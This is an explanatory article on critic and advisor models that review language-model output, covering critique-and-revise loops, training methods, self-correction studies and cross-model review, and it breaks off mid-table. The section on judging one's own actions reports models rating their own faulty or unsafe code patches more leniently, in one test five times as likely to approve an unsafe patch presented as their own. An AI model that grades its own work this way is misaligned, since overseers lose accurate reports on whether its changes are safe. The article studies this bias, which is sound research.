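# Critic and advisor models that give feedback to a language model

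## What critic and advisor models do

A critic model is a language model that reads another language model's output, such as an answer, a plan or half-finished code, and writes feedback on it. The model that produces the output is the generator, which some papers call the actor, student, executor or policy. A generator that works in many steps, running tools and reading the results before it acts again, is an agent. A critic whose feedback is mainly about what the agent should do next is an advisor. Developers add a critic hoping it will catch errors the generator missed. This requires extra computation, and the generator may follow bad feedback and spoil work that was already right.

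### The critique-and-revise loop

Suppose a user asks for a Python function that returns the second-largest distinct number in a list. The generator writes `return sorted(xs)[-2]`, which sorts the list and returns the second-to-last item. This correctly gives 5 for the list 3, 8, 5, but for 8, 8, 5 it gives 8 instead of 5 because the largest number occurs twice.

A program now gives the request and the function to the critic. The critic writes that repeated values break the function, that 8, 8, 5 should give 5, and that the code needs to remove duplicates before it sorts. The program passes this feedback to the generator along with the request and the first draft, and the generator writes `return sorted(set(xs))[-2]`. The loop can stop there, or the critic can review the new version. This time it might notice that the function crashes on the list 8, 8, which has no second-largest number.

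Only the generator's context changed between the two drafts. The context is all the text a model can refer to while it writes, and Anthropic's *Context windows*, a guide for developers, likens it to working memory. In a conversation, the user and the model take turns, and each new turn joins the earlier ones in the context. The critique is more text in that context. Developers also choose what goes into the critic's context. They might include the whole conversation, or they might use a fresh context, a new session that holds the function but not the exchange that led to it. If the generator is an agent, the critic may read the trajectory, which is the full record of the agent's actions and the results it saw.

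### Scores, verdicts, critiques and advice

Feedback on the faulty function could have come in other forms. With a score, say 0.4 out of 1, the receiver can rank several drafts and keep the best. With a verdict of "fail", it can decide whether to stop or try again. Unlike a score or verdict, a critique identifies repeated values as the problem, so the generator can go to the line that needs changing. Advice on strategy covers what to do next, such as writing tests for repeated values and very short lists before revising.

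In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) trained models to do several of these jobs separately. In one example, the model was asked to summarise the setting of a story and described a medieval kingdom. The verdict was that the answer had a flaw, the critique was that it should mention that the setting is a video game, and the revised answer mentioned Minecraft. Their models were better at recognising a flawed answer than at describing the flaw, so a model that grades well may still be a poor critic. The researchers found no clear sign that larger models closed this gap.

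How much the wording of feedback matters depends on the task. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) prompted models for feedback that was specific (it pointed to particular phrases in the output) and actionable (it proposed a concrete change). The paper compared this with generic feedback, such as "improve the efficiency of the code", and with revision without feedback. When the task was to make programs faster, the success rate was 27.5% with specific, actionable feedback, 26.0% with generic feedback and 24.8% with none. When the task was to reverse the sentiment of a text, the rates were 43.2%, 31.2% and zero.

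Feedback can be so specific that the critic ends up doing the generator's work. One sample critique in *Self-Refine* is of a slow program that adds up the numbers from 1 to *n*, and it supplies the formula that replaces the loop. If the critic writes the answer and the generator transcribes it (solution copying), any gain comes from the critic's skill at the task. Advisors tend to leave more of the work to the generator. The advisor in *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) reads the task and the whole trajectory and recommends next steps, but it cannot run tools or submit the final answer.

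A verdict and a critique can also depend on each other, as Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) found with *Reflexion*, a method in which an agent fails, writes down why, and tries again with that note in its context. In one household simulation, an agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It picked up the mug, went to a desk that had no lamp, and failed. The only feedback was that it had failed, and from this the model wrote a reflection saying that the lamp was on the first desk and that the agent should start there. The second attempt succeeded.

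The team then tested the parts of the method separately on 50 hard Rust programming problems. GPT-4 alone solved 60% of them. With its own tests and written reflection on the failures, it solved 68%. Tests without reflection left it at 60%, and reflection without tests lowered it to 52%, because the model could not tell whether its program was already correct and kept making harmful edits. Each eight-point difference is only four problems, so the exact sizes mean little, but the direction is plausible because a critic that always finds something to change will damage good work. An overall success rate combines two effects that are worth measuring separately. The recovery rate is the share of would-be failures that feedback turns into successes, and the disruption rate is the share of would-be successes that it turns into failures.

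### Who receives the feedback

*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods that improve models through feedback in words, groups these methods by when the feedback takes effect and what it modifies. Feedback given to the generator while it works affects only the current task, unless it is stored in a memory, whereas feedback used in training changes the model for every later task. In the survey's example, a coding agent repairs a reported bug by running the tests, reading the error messages, criticising its own patch and revising it. Its developers later train the model on the successful and failed attempts, so the same error message can help with both the current repair and future tasks.

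The generator receives the feedback in the loop above. It has to identify good feedback, act on it, and ideally ignore the rest.

Critiques can also go to a human supervisor. People grade model outputs and developers train on those grades, so a model can learn to produce flaws that graders regularly miss. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (Saunders et al., 2022) reported that people who saw model-written critiques found about 50% more flaws in summaries than people who worked unaided. When human writers had made the summaries deliberately misleading, critiques raised the share of readers who spotted the planted flaw from 27% to 45%, though most still missed it. The task was also easy by design. A person can evaluate such a summary in about ten minutes, and the main reason to use critics is to help with work that people can't check so easily. CriticGPT (2024) applied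 the same idea to bugs in code.

The third receiver of feedback is a training process. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that a pass/fail reward supplies a single bit of information per attempt, while a worked solution supplies much more but is expensive to collect. Written feedback falls in between. They wanted a model that no longer needs the critique, since users want a good answer the first time. Ordinary training on two-turn conversations improved the second answer but barely improved the first, because the model had learned to use feedback when it was there. One of their remedies trains the model to produce the improved second answer from the original question alone.

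### How developers train these models

A frozen model's weights, the numbers that determine what it writes, stay fixed while developers train another model to work with it. Developers often have to leave the generator frozen because the company that owns it sells access but keeps the weights. *RL4F* (Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues, 2023) adds that a small critic costs far less to train, and that specialising a general-purpose model for one task may disturb its other abilities. The drawback is that the generator must read the feedback every time. In *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (2026), an agent with an advisor cost 23% more per query on a finance benchmark than the same agent without one. It still cost 37% less than the agent's own high-effort setting, and it scored higher than that setting.

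Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example outputs by raising the probability it gives to each successive word. For a critic, the examples are good critiques. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes supervised fine-tuning as the stage where a model learns formats and the basics of following instructions.

Preference training needs two responses to the same question and a judgement of which is better. The common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), makes the better response more likely relative to the worse one, and a setting controls how far the model may move from a reference copy (Zhang, Liu and Wei, 2026, *WildTrace*).

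In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, a program or another model assigns each one a reward, and training makes the attempts with higher rewards more likely. A widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several attempts at one question, subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, and divides by the spread of the rewards. If one of four attempts succeeds with a reward of 1 and the others get 0, the subtraction gives +0.75 for the success and −0.25 for each failure. If all four succeed or all four fail, every attempt gets zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

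An outcome reward is based on the final result of the task. A critic trained with one is rewarded if the revised function passes its tests, even if the critique is clumsy. On-policy text is text that the model under study has just produced, as opposed to text from people or other models. "Critic" also has an older meaning in reinforcement learning, where it refers to a network that estimates future reward as a number and writes no feedback. GRPO does not use that kind of critic, which is unrelated to the models described here.

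### From written critiques to advisors

The early results come from models that current ones have long surpassed. In 2022 Saunders and colleagues fine-tuned models on critiques that people had written, mainly to help human graders. In March 2023 two papers used feedback to help the model improve its own output. *Self-Refine* used one model, without training, and gave it separate prompts for the draft, the feedback and the revision. The average gain across seven tasks was about 20 percentage points. GPT-4's score for dialogue, based on which response judges preferred, rose from 25.4% to 74.6%, but its score in mathematics rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. Errors in mathematics were hard to find, and the feedback from ChatGPT, which was also tested, was that everything looked good in 94% of cases. When an outside source indicated whether the answer was wrong, the gains exceeded five points. *Reflexion*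 was built for repeated attempts and kept up to three past reflections in memory. An agent using it completed 130 of 134 simulated household tasks, but there was little or no improvement on a shopping website, where the reflections were unhelpful, or with a weaker model on Python problems.

Separately trained critics followed within weeks. In *REFINER*, Paul, Ismayilzada and colleagues (2023) automatically corrupted correct reasoning steps and trained a small model to identify each error's type and position. Its feedback raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on a set of arithmetic word problems from 67.1% to 70.6% without changing GPT-3.5. *RL4F* trained a critic for a frozen GPT-3 more than 200 times the critic's size, and rewarded the critic for improvements in GPT-3's revised output. *Shepherd* (2023) fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on only 8,000 examples of feedback, and human judges rated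 its critiques about as highly as ChatGPT's.

As generators became agents, feedback moved from finished answers to work in progress. In *How to Train Your Advisor* (2026, first released in 2025), Asawa, Zhu and colleagues trained small advisors to steer frozen commercial models. In April 2026, Anthropic began selling the arrangement as a tool whose advisor returns "a plan, a correction, or a stop signal". The critic in *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026) reads a coding agent's trajectory every five or ten steps. The advisor in *AdviSD* (2026) may decline to give advice. The search agent in *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026) decides when to ask for advice but cannot ask a specific question.

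Tayal and colleagues observe that developers still typically use the same model to generate text and to criticise it. They argue for dedicated critics because, in their reading of the literature, these consistently do better. *Shepherd*, one of their examples, is weaker evidence for this than they suggest. It beat two other fine-tuned models, Alpaca and SelFee, but human judges rated it only equal to ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot.

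## How a separate reader differs from a model rereading its own text

The generator that wrote `sorted(xs)[-2]` might find the problem with repeated values if asked to check its own work. Giving the function to a separate reader changes at least one of five things, and each change can fix a different fault.

| What changes | In the example | Fault it can cure |
|---|---|---|
| Conversational role | The function arrives in a user's message, not in the model's own turn | The model could correct the error but lets text in its own turn stand |
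| Surrounding context | The reader sees the function without the conversation that led to it | Earlier reasoning pulls the reader back to the same answer |
| Weights | A different model reads the function | The generator lacks the knowledge or skill to see the error |
| Information and tools | The reader can run the function on 8, 8, 5 | Nothing in the text settles whether the function is right |
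| Training | The reader has practised finding and correcting errors | The model has the knowledge but rarely starts to check |

Sending the function to another company's model changes the role, the context and the weights all at once, so if the review is better, we can't tell which of them helped. The most useful experiments change one or two of these and keep the rest fixed.

### The same error in two places

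A chat model receives a conversation as one long text, with markers showing whether the user or the model wrote each part. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) uses these markers to change only whether an error is attributed to the user or the model. In one condition, the user asks what 1 + 1 is, and the model's turn already contains the statement that the answer is 3. The model continues from there and can either correct the statement or stop. In the other condition, the same statement ends the user's message, and the model replies to it. If a model corrects the statement only when it comes from the user, lack of knowledge can't explain why it leaves the error in its own turn.

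Tsui calls the gap between the two conditions the self-correction blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's turn)

Accuracy is the share of problems on which the model reaches the right final answer despite a planted mistake. On school arithmetic problems, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy was 65.2% when the mistake was in the user's message and 1.9% when it was in the model's own turn. The blind spot is the proportional drop from the first accuracy to the second, so zero means that accuracy is the same in both cases. For Llama-3.1-8B it is 1 − 0.019/0.652, or 97.1%. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 97.4% and 65.5% on the same problems, so its blind spot is 32.8%.

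The benchmark has 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school arithmetic problems, and 448 harder mathematics problems with errors that language models had actually made. Tsui tested 14 open models that either had no special training in long reasoning or had long reasoning switched off. Their blind spots averaged 64.5%. On the arithmetic problems, average accuracy was 88.1% when the error was in the user's message and 18.3% when it was in the model's turn.

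Tsui then added "Wait" after the error in the model's turn. This reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average and raised accuracy on the arithmetic problems from 18.3% to 79.6%. "But" and "However" helped less, raising accuracy to about 60%. These words contain no information about arithmetic, so the models must already have been able to make most of the corrections.

The result doesn't necessarily show that models favour their own work, because, as Tsui acknowledges, the design can't separate authorship from the position of the text in the conversation. When the error is in the model's own turn, the model has just finished an answer and nobody has asked it to check anything, so it would normally stop. Adding "Wait" leaves the error in the model's own turn and only makes stopping less natural, yet it recovers most of the lost accuracy. This suggests that much of the blind spot is a failure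 to start checking.

The role itself also has an effect. Tsui compared the activations (the numbers a network computes as it reads) when an error was in the user's message and when it was in the model's own turn, and found a consistent difference. Shifting Llama-3.1-8B's activations towards the user's-message state raised its accuracy on errors in its own turn from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a random shift of the same size left it at 1.9%. "Wait" barely moved the activations in this direction, so it seems to work through a different mechanism. Tsui ran this analysis on only two models, both with seven or eight billion parameters.

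Training can teach a model to correct its own text. In the ordinary fine-tuning datasets that Tsui examined, the median example contained no correction words such as "Wait" or "However". In one dataset written by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, the median example contained 170. Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 traces of this kind, and the blind spot fell by 76.0% on average. The model also improved on mathematics problems, although more than 98% of the traces had nothing to do with mathematics.

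Part of that improvement comes from the model getting worse at correcting errors in the user's message, which also lowers the blind spot under the formula. On the arithmetic problems, accuracy rose from 1.9% to 36.3% when the error was in the model's turn, but fell from 65.2% to 55.6% when it was in the user's message. The blind spot fell to 34.7%. If accuracy on errors in the user's message had stayed at 65.2%, the blind spot would have been 44.3%, still less than half its starting value.

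Reasoning models had small or negative blind spots. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning scored 91.6% on arithmetic errors in its own turn and 88.9% on those in the user's turn. The average blind spot of 64.5% therefore describes models that answer without long reasoning, and developers shouldn't apply it to current reasoning models.

### Mistakes the models made themselves

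Nearly all of these results come from tests on text that the tested model did not write. Llama-3.1-8B would seldom write that 1 + 1 is 3, and planted mistakes tend to be in problems that the model could have solved. Tsui therefore ran a second test with on-policy errors, which small models had made and left uncorrected in their own answers. Tsui put each error into a user's message and counted how often the same model corrected it.

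Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2-7B corrected between 4.3% and 10.8% of their own mistakes. Llama-3.1-8B corrected 9.9% of 274 errors in mathematical reasoning, 4.3% of 138 errors in a second mathematics collection, and 10.8% of 130 factual errors. Without the olympiad-level problems, the rates on the first mathematics collection rose to between 10.5% and 12.5%. The samples are small, and the 10.8% figure has a margin of error of about five points either way.

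The blind-spot formula is useless here because these are all errors that the model failed to correct in its own turn. Its accuracy there is zero by definition, so the formula would give 100% to any model that corrected even one error in the user's message. Tsui describes the 4.3% to 10.8% as a lower bound on the errors that a model had the knowledge to catch, since it may have had the knowledge to catch others but not used it. The figure could still overestimate the effect of changing the role, because a model that answers the same question again will sometimes get it right, whoever seems to have written the first answer.

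This test matters as much as the headline result because a critic in use mostly reads errors that a generator actually made. Llama-3.1-8B corrected 65.2% of planted arithmetic errors in a user's message, but at most about a tenth of its own errors in the same position. Giving these three small models a new role without changing their weights left roughly nine in ten of their own errors uncorrected. A model tends to make errors where it is weak, and it is usually still weak there when it reads those errors as someone else's.

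### Judging one's own actions

Developers often ask a model whether its work is correct or safe, for example before a coding agent submits a change. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) studied such requests by asking ten models for ratings in three ways. In a fresh context, the work appeared in a user's message. In the previous-turn format, the work was in the model's last turn, and the user then asked for a rating. In the same-turn format, the model produced the work and rated it in a single response.

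In one of their experiments, models wrote patches for real software issues, and a patch counted as correct if it passed the project's own tests. The researchers measured the ratings by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one, with ties counting as half. Suppose two correct patches get 9 and 7, and two faulty ones get 8 and 3. Of the four pairs of a correct and a faulty patch, only the 7 and the 8 are in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random ratings give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

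When a model rated patches in a fresh context, its ratings separated correct patches from faulty ones with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the patch was in the model's previous turn, and to 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the patch in the same turn. The share of pairs in which the model rated the faulty patch above the correct one therefore rose from about 1 in 100 to 8 and 11 in 100. Ratings of correct patches changed little, but ratings rose for faulty patches, the ones a reviewer is supposed to stop. In one security test, a model was five times as likely to approve an unsafe patch when it judged the patch as its own.

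Telling the model who wrote the patch made little difference to its ratings. Khullar and colleagues kept the fresh context and said that the patch came from the same model, said that it came from another model, or did not name a source. A model's average rating typically varied by no more than half a point on a ten-point scale across these conditions. A developer who leaves the patch in the same conversation and adds "judge this as if someone else wrote it" should therefore not expect the instruction to help much.

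Khullar and colleagues also varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before it rated the harmfulness of code, and longer reasoning did not consistently shrink the bias. This is compatible with the small blind spots of Tsui's reasoning models, because Tsui counted how often a model recovers from an error while it is still answering, whereas Khullar and colleagues measured how it grades the work afterwards.

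The bias was strongest when the model rated work it had just produced. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated patches by GPT-5 in the formats that presented them as its own, the AUROC stayed at 0.99. A developer who tests a self-reviewing agent on a fixed collection of other people's code may therefore miss the bias and choose an approval threshold that is too lenient for real use. Tsui found a large gap with text the model hadn't written, but never asked the model to check it. When asked, a model often judges such text fairly even in its own turn, and the remaining bias mainly affects its judgement of its own work.

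The bias did not appear for every model in every setting. Khullar and colleagues tested short, simple exchanges but not long agent sessions, so the size of the bias in those sessions is unknown. The fresh context also changed two things at once, moving the patch into a user's message and removing the conversation around it.

### What earlier text does to a second look

*The Cost of Conversation* (2026) tests models in a conversation where they receive clues about a video one at a time and commit to an answer after each. When a new clue ruled out an answer that had fitted all the earlier ones, fourteen open models repeated the refuted answer in 29.0% to 65.0% of cases, and four frontier models did so in 14.7% to 29.4%. Some of the repeats may come from misreading the clue, which a new session would not fix.

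Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *AhaPro*, separated these two causes more cleanly. They gave eleven models 400 rebus puzzles, which use pictures and the arrangement of characters to represent a word or phrase, and followed the visible reasoning step by step. In 32.7% to 66.9% of the traces where a model explicitly recognised that a candidate answer conflicted with a clue, no effective revision followed. The researchers then let models continue from the point of conflict, either with or without the earlier reasoning. Without it, the models kept the wrong candidate significantly less often but reached the right answer only slightly more often.

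A fresh context can stop a bad answer from influencing the reader, but it doesn't supply a good one. It also removes requirements that the user stated earlier, which a reviewer may need. Direct trials of fresh-session review have had mixed results. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, found it better than a second review in the same session, but not reliably better than a single same-session review.

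### The argument over self-correction

The oldest form of this debate is about whether a model can improve an answer without outside feedback, which researchers call intrinsic self-correction. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a 2024 survey, traces the hope that it can to the hypothesis that recognising errors is easier than avoiding them. If so, rereading an answer should help even when nothing else changes.

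Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that models of the time became less accurate after reviewing their own answers. They prompted a model to answer, review its answer, and answer again. On a sample of 200 school arithmetic problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round, a net loss of eight correct answers, and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on common-sense multiple-choice questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1%. The wrong options in those questions often look relevant, and asking a model to find problems with its answer can push it towards one of them.

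Earlier papers had reported gains on the same tasks, but Huang and colleagues found that some of those gains came from using the correct answers to decide when to stop. The loop ends as soon as the model gives the right answer, so the model can't then change it to a wrong one. With this help, GPT-4's accuracy rose to 97.5% and GPT-3.5's to 89.7%. On a multiple-choice question, each retry also rules out one option. These results show how much a perfect outside check can help, but a user who already had the right answer would not need the model.

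Huang and colleagues raised two further objections that apply to any test of a critic. The first is that feedback uses extra responses, which may improve accuracy more if they are used for a simple majority vote. On arithmetic, three copies of a model that debated for two rounds, using nine responses in all, scored 83.0%, while a majority vote over nine independent answers scored 88.2%. The second is that feedback can appear to help because the first prompt was weak. On a writing task from *Self-Refine*, the feedback prompt contained requirements that the first prompt had not made clear. When Huang and colleagues added these to the first prompt, the first drafts scored 81.8%, and self-correction lowered this to 75.1%.

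Newer results are less one-sided. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 open models on yes/no reading questions, arithmetic and questions about cause and effect. Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task, including 20 of 28 on the reading questions. The change in accuracy follows from the recovery and disruption rates:

change in accuracy = (share wrong at first × recovery rate) − (share right at first × disruption rate)

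Two of Zhang's cases show how much the net change in accuracy depends on a model's initial accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B on arithmetic and Llama-3.1-70B on reading both corrected 35.0% of their wrong answers, but the smaller model changed 19.1% of its right answers to wrong ones, compared with 5.4% for the larger model. The smaller model still gained 25.5 points, because it started at 17.4% accuracy and had few right answers to lose. The larger model started at about 89% and lost 1.1 points. A model that is right 90% of the time has to correct wrong answers at nine times the rate it spoils right ones to maintain its accuracy.

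The 25.5-point gain is also somewhat suspect. In Tsui's tests, the same Llama-3.1-8B solved 65.2% of nearly the same arithmetic problems even after a user had shown it a wrong solution. Zhang's first-attempt score of 17.4% suggests that something in the set-up lowered the accuracy of the first answers, which is the weak-first-prompt problem again. The second pass may have corrected for that more than it fixed any reasoning.

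The wording of the instruction to revise also affects accuracy. Zhang gave 11 models the same first answers on the reading questions with five different instructions to revise. All five lowered average accuracy, a neutral one the least. Instructions that pressed the model to switch answers added more disruptions than recoveries.

Self-correction succeeds most clearly on tasks where checking an answer is much easier than finding it. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) included satisfiability problems, which ask for true or false values that make a logical formula true. For "(A or B) and (not A or C)", a model can substitute its proposed values and check whether each bracket is true. Across five models, self-correction removed an average of about 66% of the errors on these problems. Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, correcting about 74%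 of its wrong answers and making none of its right answers wrong.

On multiple-choice questions from BBEH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, the same model corrected about 20% of its wrong answers but made about 38% of its right ones wrong, and its accuracy fell from 35.0% to 34.5%. The prompts differed between the two benchmarks, so the task may not explain all of the contrast. But the pattern also held within BBEH, where Stav and colleagues had two strong models score each type of task. Gains were larger where answers were easier to verify (a rank correlation of 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement) and where the task needed more reasoning (0.54). Tasks low on both, such as recommending films, showed little gain or a loss. The study did not compare self-correction with a vote over several fresh answers, so it does not answer Huang and colleagues' objection about compute.

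Even reasoning models can become less accurate when they critique and revise their own answers. In *Beyond Output Critique*, Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested four existing methods for doing this on puzzles, chess problems and competition mathematics. All four lowered the average accuracy of both o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. The *Self-Refine* method reduced DeepSeek-R1's accuracy from 84.7% to 52.0% on a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression equal to 24. Average accuracy rose from 73% to 78% for o3-mini and from 69% to 72% for DeepSeek-R1 when the model first restated the task as a list of its variables and constraints and then answered again. Part of this gain may come from a better prompt, which a developer could also use for the first answer.

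A second self-review can also undo part of the first one's benefit. *SciΠvot* (2026) tests the judgement of AI research agents at turning points in scientific projects. Five models reconsidered their answers and could read more of the project files, but nobody told them whether they were right. The first review repaired 422 errors and introduced 302. The second repaired 264 and introduced 305, so the models did worse than if they had stopped after the first.

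### Errors that need new knowledge or evidence

*More Yap Less Meaning* (Igitkhanian and Arakelyan, 2026) tested whether small models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, could give themselves useful feedback. Each model saw its own wrong reasoning and the correct answer, wrote a hint that did not give the answer away, and then tried the question again with the hint. Accuracy rose by an average of only 4.4 points. Many hints were too general or illogical, and longer hints were associated with smaller gains. Writing a useful hint without revealing the answer is harder than criticising openly, and larger models may do better. Still, these models could not work out what was wrong with their reasoning, even when they were shown the correct answer and given a fresh start.

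A model with different weights can supply what the generator lacks. Wan and colleagues gave two smaller models task restatements written by a larger one, and accuracy more than doubled on average for both. The restatements include a solution strategy, so the larger model had already worked out part of the solution. Tayal and colleagues point out that when an error comes from a fact the generator never learned, its own feedback can't identify what is missing. A second model helps only if it knows that fact, and it makes errors of its own. In one test from *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model* (2026), Qwen3-8B answered 783 of 1,000 mathematics questions correctly alone, 788 after reviewing its own answers, and 743 after reviewing another model's.

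Some questions can't be answered from the text alone, even by a separate reader. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that a critique from a second model call is not external evidence merely because the call was separate. Without an independent observation, the critique is another inference from mostly the same information. A second model may happen to know that a library function has changed, but confirming the change requires running the code, and even then a failing test may reveal a symptom without its cause.

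Rereading can catch errors that are visible in the text and that the model has the skill to recognise, such as an arithmetic slip, a broken constraint, or a contradiction between two paragraphs. Another example is using `sorted(xs)[-2]` to find the second-largest distinct value, which fails when the largest value is repeated. Explicitly asking the model to check may be enough to find these errors, and a fresh context helps when the earlier conversation keeps leading it back to the same answer. Catching errors that come from a false belief or a method the model never mastered takes a reader with different knowledge or training, or a source to consult. Finding out whether a file exists, what a customer meant, or whether a patch works on the real system requires an observation. Since a fresh session with the same model is the cheapest of these changes, a developer can try it first and see which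 errors remain before paying for a second model.

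## Choosing which model should review

A developer can get a second review from the same model in a fresh session, which takes one extra call and no new supplier. A model from another developer may have learned different things and so catch different errors. A stronger model can catch mistakes that the generator lacks the skill to see, while a cheaper one makes it affordable to review everything. Two reviewers used together can each catch what the other misses. A model from another developer is almost always also stronger or weaker than the generator, so most experiments change both the developer and the strength at once.

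### The same model in a fresh session

Song tested this option in the Cross-Context Review experiment. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 artifacts in Korean: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. In separate sessions, the same model planted five errors in each artifact, such as a business-day calculator that treated Saturdays as working days. It then reviewed each artifact in four ways: in the session that had produced it, a second time in that session, in a new session with the original request, and in a new session with the artifact alone. Song ran each review three times, for a total of 360.

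A program compared the problems in each review with the planted errors. Precision is the share of reported problems that match a planted error, and recall is the share of planted errors that the review found. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If a reviewer reports four problems and two of them match the five planted errors, precision is 50%, recall is 40% and F1 is 44%. A reviewer can't get a high F1 by flagging everything, because its precision would be too low. The scores here somewhat understate the reviewers' accuracy, since a real defect that nobody planted counts as a false alarm.

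The first version of Song's report favoured fresh sessions. In the first of three runs, a fresh session that saw only the artifact had an F1 of 37.2%, compared with 25.7% for a review in the original session. Song tested only that run for significance. Most of the advantage disappeared when Song later rechecked the records. The fresh session scored 25.0% and 23.7% in the other two runs, and the same-session review scored 28.6% in the second. In the third same-session run, 92% of the findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files. Song could not confirm that the model had produced them and excluded the run.

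With one run excluded, the averages are 28.6% for the fresh session and 27.1% for the same-session review, a difference that is not statistically significant (p = 0.26). Including that run lowers the same-session average to 24.5% and makes the difference significant. The fresh session's lead over a second same-session review, which scored 21.7%, holds whether or not the run is included.

This effect is far smaller than in the controlled tests of conversational role, where Tsui measured an average blind spot of 64.5%. Differences between the experiments could explain the gap. Tsui's models had to start checking without being asked, whereas all of Song's prompts asked for errors. The artifact's conversational role may also have hardly changed between Song's conditions. In the prompts that Song later published, the same-session review received the artifact in a new user message after the conversation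 that had produced it, although Song kept no record of what those sessions actually received.

Separate sessions had also inserted the planted errors, so the reviewer wasn't judging mistakes it had just made. Khullar and colleagues found that models' leniency towards their own work is weak or absent on supplied text. Finally, Song's measurements are noisy. The fresh session's score varied by 13.5 points between runs, and many of its reviews were in English, while the matching program looked for keywords from Korean descriptions. These problems could hide a real benefit of several points.

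Song's result is therefore weak evidence against fresh sessions when a model approves its own recent work, the case where the role effects are best supported. Starting a fresh session can also use fewer tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) than continuing the conversation. Song puts a typical review at about 5,000 tokens and a typical production session at more than 50,000.

### A model from another developer

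In a follow-up from October 2026, Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, kept the 30 artifacts, the 150 planted errors and the four sets of Claude reviews, and added three outside reviewers. Each reviewed the artifacts with and without the original request, which made ten conditions and 900 sessions. Song excluded the doubtful run and 14 failed calls. The fresh-session scores were:

| Reviewer | F1, artifact only | F1, artifact and request |
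|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 32.1% | 32.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.0% | 26.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.6% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.0% | 24.0% |

None of these differs significantly from Claude's 28.6%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cheap outside reviewer, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work in the original session.

Pairs of reviewers differed more. In the first run, a fresh Claude session matched 56 planted errors and GPT-5.4, also without the request, matched 64. 35 of these were the same, so together they matched 85 of the 150, or 56.7%. Two fresh Claude sessions together matched 64, or 42.7%. The 14-point gap is significant (95% confidence interval 6.7 to 22.0 points). Both percentages are the best that Song obtained from any combination of runs. Across all combinations, mixed pairs matched 44.7% to 56.7% and pairs of Claude sessions matched 30.0% to 42.7%, so even the worst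 mixed pair beat the best pair of Claude sessions.

GPT-5.4 alone matched as many errors as two Claude sessions together, so the mixed pair may have gained from including a better reviewer. On the 29 artifacts with complete records, the mixed pair matched 82 of 145 errors and a pair of GPT-5.4 reviews matched 76, a difference compatible with chance (adjusted p = 0.184). A developer who can run two reviews has some reason to prefer a fresh session plus a strong outside model over two fresh sessions, but two reviews by the strong outside model may do just as well.

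An experiment needs at least two generators to tell whether a reviewer helps because it differs from the generator or because it is more capable. Suppose Claude and GPT-5.4 had each written artifacts and each reviewed both sets. If difference helps, each model should do better on the other's work. If capability helps, one model should be the better reviewer of both sets. Song's experiment included only Claude's work and only one outside model at each level of capability, so GPT-5.4's results fit either explanation. Gemini 2.5 Flash's results show only that coming from another developer is not enough to make a reviewer helpful.

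Finding different errors is also weaker evidence than it looks, because two runs of the same model find different errors too. In *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a report on AI code review, two models from different families each reported problems that the other missed. Nobody had run the same model twice, so variation between runs could explain the difference. In Song's repeated runs, two fresh Claude sessions shared 52.2% of the errors that either one found, while a Claude session and a GPT-5.4 session shared 46.1%. Changing the model lowered the overlap by only about six points.

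The best reviewer may depend on the material. On code, the fresh Claude session had the highest F1, 40.7% against GPT-5.4's 37.2%. On tutorials, its F1 was 24.5%, while all six outside conditions scored between 30.1% and 42.1%. Song used only ten artifacts of each type and did not test these differences, so I would treat them as a reason to try both reviewers on one's own material.

 

Outside reviewers also raised false alarms. By Song's rough keyword count, 9.4% of their unmatched findings came from gaps in the reviewer's knowledge, and most of these claimed that a real tool or feature did not exist. When Song repeated the two-review comparison with older models, on published outputs from another benchmark, the mixed pair's advantage was 0.5 points, indistinguishable from zero.

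### A stronger reviewer or a cheaper one

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, used the crossed design that Song's experiment lacked. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote solutions to 116 programming problems, and each then reviewed both sets of drafts. The reviewer could not run the code and had to submit either the original draft or a corrected version. The table gives the share of programs that passed hidden tests.

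| Writer | No review | Claude reviews | GPT-5.5 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
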